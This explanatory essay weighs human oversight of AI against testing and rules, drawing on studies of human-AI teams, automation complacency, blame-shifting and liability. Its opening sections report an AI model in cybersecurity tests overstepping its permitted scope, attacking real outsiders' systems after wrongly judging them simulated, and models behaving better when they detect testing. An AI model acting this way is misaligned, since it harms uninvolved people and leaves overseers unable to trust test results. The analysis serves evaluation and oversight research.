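More testing can make up for less human control only if the agent behaves in tests as it does in use. If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, even 300,000 good results may be poor evidence of its failure rate in use.

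A model may also behave worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, investigated this possibility after an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people uninvolved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. They found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

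In many cases the model attacked even though, when the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This suggests that understanding the situation would not always have stopped it. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

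This recommendation makes sense because an agent in real use could also mistake a real person for a simulated one. A bad result is therefore informative even if the agent suspected it was being tested, though a good result is then harder to interpret. Observing an agent during real work, as in the clinic example, avoids some of this difficulty. However, someone was approving each change during that period, and an agent might behave differently once it could act alone. The later random checks would help to reveal any such difference.

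### Tests that affect the outside world

Testing an agent can itself do harm, because the agent acts during the test. In the most serious case described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by someone outside the test. UK AISI reports that this caused no real-world harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond its permitted scope in nine of 43 test runs. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was then standard in its cybersecurity tests but no longer is. Anthropic's generally released models include safeguards against cyberattacks that were switched off for these tests, so the nine runs don't show how often those models would go beyond their permitted scope.

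Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. It did not find the fourth, from January 2026, until August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious.

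In the January test, the people in charge had nominal control because they could have stopped the model at any time. But nobody noticed what it was doing until months later, so their catch rate for that failure was zero. The 2019 principle also applies to tests, so the less closely people can watch a test, the more reliably other limits have to contain it.

Stricter containment makes a test safer but less like real use. An agent without internet access can't reach an outsider's computer, but its testers can't learn how it would behave online, and the model may more easily recognise that the setting is artificial. A developer could start with closed tests, then let the agent do real work with few permissions and add more as evidence accumulates. The clinics' agent could first move bookings in a copy of the system, and later move real ones with a receptionist's approval. If the chain relied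 on her to catch mistakes during that period, it would also have to plant a few errors to test whether she caught them.

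## The case for the principle, premise by premise

Four claims together support the 2019 principle:

1. A person who can correct an AI system reduces the harm it is likely to do.
2. Testing and rules can reduce the same harm.
3. Regulators can tell how much control people keep.
4. The risk that society tolerates should not depend on whether a person supervises the system.

For example, the two welfare offices use the same software, but a caseworker reads the refusals at only one of them. If the caseworker stops some of the wrongful refusals, the other office does more harm. If claimants at both offices deserve equal protection, the office where nobody reads the refusals needs other safeguards to make up for the missing review. An inspector can enforce these extra requirements only if she can tell which office has to meet them.

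### Whether a person reduces harm

People can make a good system worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together performed.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, such as chatbots, in *AutoAnalysis*. This time AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted figures from 420 papers. The table gives the average differences, expressed in standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary), with 95% confidence intervals.

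| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 better (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 better (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | 0.23 worse (0.07 to 0.39) | 0.35 worse (0.18 to 0.52) |

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when it counted only studies from 2022 and 2023. The loss might therefore have been disappearing, but the 2026 result makes this less likely. That result also has a weakness, because only 54 of the experiments had tested the AI alone.

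Neither average directly measures whether a supervised system does better than the same system left alone. The 2024 analysis comes closer when it separates the experiments by whether the AI or the people were better at the task. Adding people made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own when the AI was better, but when the people were better, the combination did better than either alone.

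Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows the same pattern. Participants used an AI system for different tasks, with the same accuracy and interface in each.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an overseer becomes less useful as the system becomes better than her at the task, and eventually she does more harm than good.

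But these experiments measured performance, not harm, and overriding a correct output may do much less damage than missing a failure. Also, in more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. A caseworker who can only delay a refusal has fewer chances than they did to turn a correct output into a wrong decision.

How much a person adds also depends on whether she and the system make the same mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on how much their errors can overlap if the two together are to outperform either alone, and finds that current models don't naturally meet these conditions on a range of forecasting tests. Instructing the models to make different errors from people had little effect. Dividing the work may help more. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better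 together when they handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways too.

The first premise therefore holds only for overseers who prevent more harm than they cause.

### The dangerous middle

A related objection is that risk is highest at middle levels of autonomy, where a person supervises a system but rarely has to act. Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, describes a car that makes the right decision 99.99% of the time, so that its driver has to grab the wheel on one day in 100. She relaxes, her driving skills fade, and after a couple of months the car crashes. Cook (2018), in *The valley of medium reliability*, gives the example of satellite navigation, which became dangerous when it was good enough that people trusted it before it was reliable enough to justify that trust.

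*Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) cites nearly 70 years of research against relying on people to supervise machines in complex, safety-critical settings without considering the abilities of both. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes the "lumberjack" analogy, in which more automation improves routine work but makes people much worse at noticing and reacting to failures.

IIHS, the US insurance industry's road safety institute, reports on people who drove Volvos with a driver assistance system in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start.

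Whether this creates a peak in risk depends on how fast attention falls as the system improves. The table shows invented numbers for a car across four versions of its software.

| Trips with a dangerous mistake | Mistakes the driver corrects | Uncorrected mistakes per 100,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0% | 1 |

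When the software's mistakes fall from 1 in 100 trips to 1 in 1,000, the share the driver misses rises from 1% to 20%, so the risk of an uncaught mistake doubles. After that, the software improves faster than her attention fades, so the risk falls.

Such a peak is possible only if the driver is very attentive to begin with. If she already misses 20% of the software's mistakes, that share can rise at most fivefold, so software that makes a tenth as many mistakes is safer even if she falls asleep.

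Crash data have not shown that risk peaks at intermediate levels of autonomy. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, found that Nissans with a driver assistance system had 26% fewer rear-end crashes on motorway-like roads than those with automatic emergency braking alone. But they also had 43% fewer on slow roads, where drivers would rarely have used the system, so something else, such as better headlights, may explain the difference. The lack of a clear benefit doesn't mean that such systems cause crashes, or that risk is lower at higher and lower levels of autonomy.

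In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) conclude instead that risks to people rise with a system's autonomy. They collected statements about AI agents from products, surveys, case studies and news articles, then sorted the benefits and risks under values such as safety, privacy and accuracy. Their method identifies ways more autonomy can do harm but doesn't measure how often the harm occurs.

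Both views could be right, because they compare different things. Mitchell and colleagues consider what happens as users give up control of an agent. People who claim there is a dangerous middle usually compare a mediocre system that a person supervises with an excellent one that drives itself. The 2019 principle doesn't cover that comparison, because it holds everything except human control equal. The car that makes a mistake on 1 trip in 10,000 still becomes slightly more dangerous without a driver who corrects 10% of its mistakes.

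### What testing can't replace

Testing and rules can reduce the harm from a system's mistakes, but human oversight is meant to do more than prevent mistakes. Goldenfein lists three goals that scholars have given for it: better performance, human agency and clarity about who is responsible. He adds that each is difficult to demonstrate.

One reason to involve a person in decisions is that rules can't anticipate every situation. A tenant might pay her rent late because she was in hospital, and the housing office's software would charge the standard penalty, as its designers intended. Testers would find no mistake, but a clerk might waive the penalty. Green argues that officials need this kind of discretion because public policies often have ambiguous and conflicting goals. He also recognises its drawback, since a clerk who can make an exception for one tenant can be unfair to another.

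People also care about how an office reaches a decision. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) cites research by Diebel and colleagues in which people considered decisions left entirely to AI less fair than decisions in which a person took part, and trusted the official responsible less. An office that loses this trust may struggle to get people to accept its decisions, even if it makes fewer mistakes than before.

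Rules can preserve some of what a person provides. They could require the housing office to give reasons and let the tenant appeal to someone who can cancel the penalty. In *The red flag for AI?*, Palmer recommends clear ways to contest decisions and correct them quickly, instead of a human check on every one. This works for a late fee, which the office can refund, but it works badly for an eviction, because the tenant may have lost her home before anyone hears her appeal. Palmer himself quotes the Global Privacy Assembly, an association of privacy regulators, which considers oversight unlikely to be meaningful if people can seek a remedy only after a decision has affected them.

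A human reviewer doesn't guarantee a fair process either. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that this reasoning is circular. If the score can't change any sentence, judges have no reason to use it, and if it can, their discretion doesn't remove the concern about fairness.

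Public trust is an uncertain guide to legitimacy for the same reason. Tenants might think a decision is fairer because a clerk signed the letter, even though she never read their file. If legitimacy means that people have a real chance to be heard, her signature doesn't make the decision more legitimate.

Testing and rules can therefore replace a person as a safeguard against mistakes, and an appeal can sometimes give people a hearing, but neither satisfies a right to have a human make the original decision.

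### A reviewer who takes the blame

Regulators often can't see how much control a reviewer has, and a company may benefit from keeping it unclear. Most of the New York employers that answered researchers said the city's hiring law didn't apply to them, and outsiders couldn't check. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson and colleagues give the example of a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, that excluded systems in which a person played a role. This gave companies a reason to say they had a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human did.

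The reviewer may also take the blame when the system fails. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers instead.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin applies the idea to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car's software had failed to classify her correctly. Uber settled with her family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver bore some of the blame because she had been watching television, but Uber had given her a monitoring job that people do badly.

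Htin also describes social workers who are blamed for ignoring the data if they override a risk score and a child dies, and blamed for discrimination if they follow a biased score.

In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man after facial recognition software matched him to a suspect. According to Green, the companies behind the software blamed its users, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The chief had also admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, an investigator who accepted every correct match and rejected 90% of the wrong ones would still accept about ten wrong matches for every four correct ones. The investigator in Detroit could have been more careful, but the chief and the companies had created a task at which even a very good investigator would often fail.

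Shifting the blame also weakens the incentive to test. Courts often decide whether someone was negligent with the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge:

burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

If this holds, a reasonable company should take the precaution. For example, a developer ought to run a test that costs £100,000 and would prevent £400,000 of expected harm. But if operators bear nine-tenths of the liability, the test saves the developer only £40,000, so skipping it is cheaper.

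Tschider warns that companies also use contracts to make consumers supervise AI that they can't understand. If a buyer agrees to monitor a product at all times, the seller may later blame her for an accident.

Shifting the burden of proof is part of the answer. Htin would have courts presume a developer negligent when its system causes harm that nobody can explain, unless the developer shows that it followed a recognised risk-management process. This would help victims, who rarely have access to the system's records. But a developer could follow the process and still supply a system that no one can oversee.

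*The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes rules for when responsibility passes between the computer and the driver. It would also limit when a company can use the driver's negligence as a defence. Without these rules, the computer could swerve into danger and hand over control half a second before the crash, and the driver could be held responsible.

The problem of nominal reviewers is easier to solve than that of blame. If a company has no good evidence of what its reviewers catch, a regulator can treat its system as unsupervised. Naming a reviewer who never reads the files then doesn't reduce the company's duties, although the company may still blame that person afterwards.

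### Whether caution delays safer systems

The main reason to tolerate the same risk from supervised and unsupervised cars is that a pedestrian hit by either is hurt just as badly. If regulators demand much more evidence of safety for driverless cars, people may keep driving themselves and having crashes that better cars would have avoided.

Waymo's figures give an idea of the harm a delay could do. By the company's count, its cars had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, or about 20 fewer per 100 million miles. If a regulator delayed an equally safe fleet for a year in which it would have driven 100 million miles, and people drove those miles instead, we would expect about 20 more of these crashes.

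The regulator doesn't know beforehand that a new company's cars are as safe as Waymo's. If they were twice as dangerous as human drivers, the delay would prevent about 21 serious crashes. If those are the only two possibilities, she should delay the fleet when she thinks the cars are at least about as likely to be dangerous as safe.

She can do better by allowing a small trial. Waymo's figures imply that over five million miles, human drivers would have about eight crashes in which an airbag deploys, cars like Waymo's would have one or two, and cars twice as dangerous as human drivers would have about 16. The trial would usually distinguish the safe fleet from the dangerous one long before either reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a test based on deaths. It would still not show whether the cars have a rare fault that kills people.

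Palmer, who works in cyber security, compares human review of every AI decision to an 1865 British law that required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of self-propelled vehicles, limiting them to walking pace. For most AI decisions, he would rely on tests before launch, live monitoring and automatic cut-offs. He would keep a human decision-maker for a small class of decisions that seriously affect someone. He is objecting to laws that require human review, and his objection fits well with the 2019 principle, which allows testing and rules to replace some human control.

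Applying the same risk limit to supervised and autonomous systems also protects autonomous systems from excessive demands. If a regulator accepts one death per 100 million miles from supervised cars, she can't insist on one per billion miles from driverless cars just because nobody is watching them. She can ask for more evidence that driverless cars meet the limit, since they have no driver to compensate if the estimate is wrong.

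One argument for a stricter limit is that a software fault can affect every car in a fleet on the same day, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. Palmer considers this repetition of one error at scale the distinctive risk of AI. However, supervised cars that share software have this problem too, and their drivers help only if enough of them notice the fault in time.

### Rival proposals for one system

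Critics of the 2019 principle have suggested other ways to deal with limited human control. Their proposals would have different effects on a city that uses an AI agent to decide applications for disabled parking permits, for example. The agent reads doctors' letters, checks city records and drafts an approval or refusal, which a clerk signs. It can also write and run small programs when a record is in an unfamiliar format.

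The city tolerates one wrongful refusal per 1,000 applications. The clerk catches 30% of the agent's wrongful refusals, but nobody has measured this, and the city's managers believe the figure is 90%. The numbers of tests in the table come from the rule of three.

| Approach | Tests without a wrongful refusal | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the managers' figure of 90% | 300 of the agent | Nothing |
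| Test the clerk and the agent together | 3,000 of their joint decisions | The clerk takes part in the tests |
| Give no credit for the clerk until the city shows that she helps | 3,000 of the agent, or 2,100 once the city has shown that she catches 30% | The city has to measure her catch rate to get any reduction |
| Require the same tests of every system | 3,000 of the agent | The clerk makes no difference to the number |
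| Forbid full autonomy | No set number | The agent may not run its own code beyond fixed limits |

If the city applied the 2019 principle using the managers' guess, 300 tests would support a limit of one wrongful refusal by the agent per 100 applications. The clerk would miss 70% of those refusals, so up to seven applicants in 1,000 could wrongly be denied permits, seven times as many as the city tolerates.

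*Testing the clerk and the agent together* would reveal this, because the city would count the mistakes in the final decisions. These would include correct approvals that the clerk turned into refusals, and mistakes that she and the agent both made. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend comparing the combination with people alone and AI alone, which would help the city decide whether to keep the clerk, the agent or both. At five minutes per application, the clerk would need 250 hours for the joint test, and another 250 each time the city had to repeat it.

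*Giving no credit without evidence* takes less work if the clerk turns out to be of little use, since a few dozen planted errors would show that she doesn't catch 90% of errors. Green's proposal is stricter, because the city would first have to show that the agent is suitable for the job at all. Green would accept a mostly automated decision if the permit depends on a simple medical criterion and the agent has proved trustworthy. If the permit depends on a judgement about how far someone can reasonably walk, he would leave the decision mainly to people unless research showed that the agent improved it.

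The city would then test how people work with the agent, first with members of the public and then with clerks. Green also requires public approval, modeled on cities such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the elected council's approval for surveillance technology. The process makes senior officials answerable for the system instead of the clerk. It could also take many months, during which applicants would still face any delays and mistakes in the old process.

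*Requiring the same tests of every system* is the easiest rule to enforce. An inspector wouldn't have to find out what the clerk does, and the city would gain nothing by exaggerating her role. But a city with an excellent clerk would have to run as many tests as one with no clerk, so it would have less reason to employ her or give her enough time to do her work.

Holding every system to the same standard of results is a different idea. In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen propose that courts treat a car's software as a "Computer Driver" and expect it to take the care of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. For parking permits, a standard like this would allow the same number of wrongful refusals with or without a clerk. An agent working alone would then need more tests to show that it met the standard, as the 2019 principle says.

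*Forbidding full autonomy* would address another danger, that an agent could override human control. Mitchell and colleagues worry about this in fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". If an agent did override human control, neither the clerk nor the earlier tests would offer much protection. The city would have to confine the agent's programs to a closed area or give it a fixed set of tools.

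Mitchell and colleagues point to a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way to North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example supports keeping people in charge of decisions that could start a war, but it is less relevant to an agent that runs a small program to read a parking record.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Some people who want to build it expect it to be fully autonomous, and supporters hope it could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit in giving up control completely.

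The scope of their ban is uncertain. In their table of autonomy levels, any agent that creates and executes new code is fully autonomous, which would include the coding agents many programmers already use. The definition in their text would allow such agents if they stay within set limits. Under either version, the city could remove the agent's ability to write code and then let it send refusals that no one had read. The ban would keep the agent within its limits, but the applicants would still depend on how well the city had tested it.
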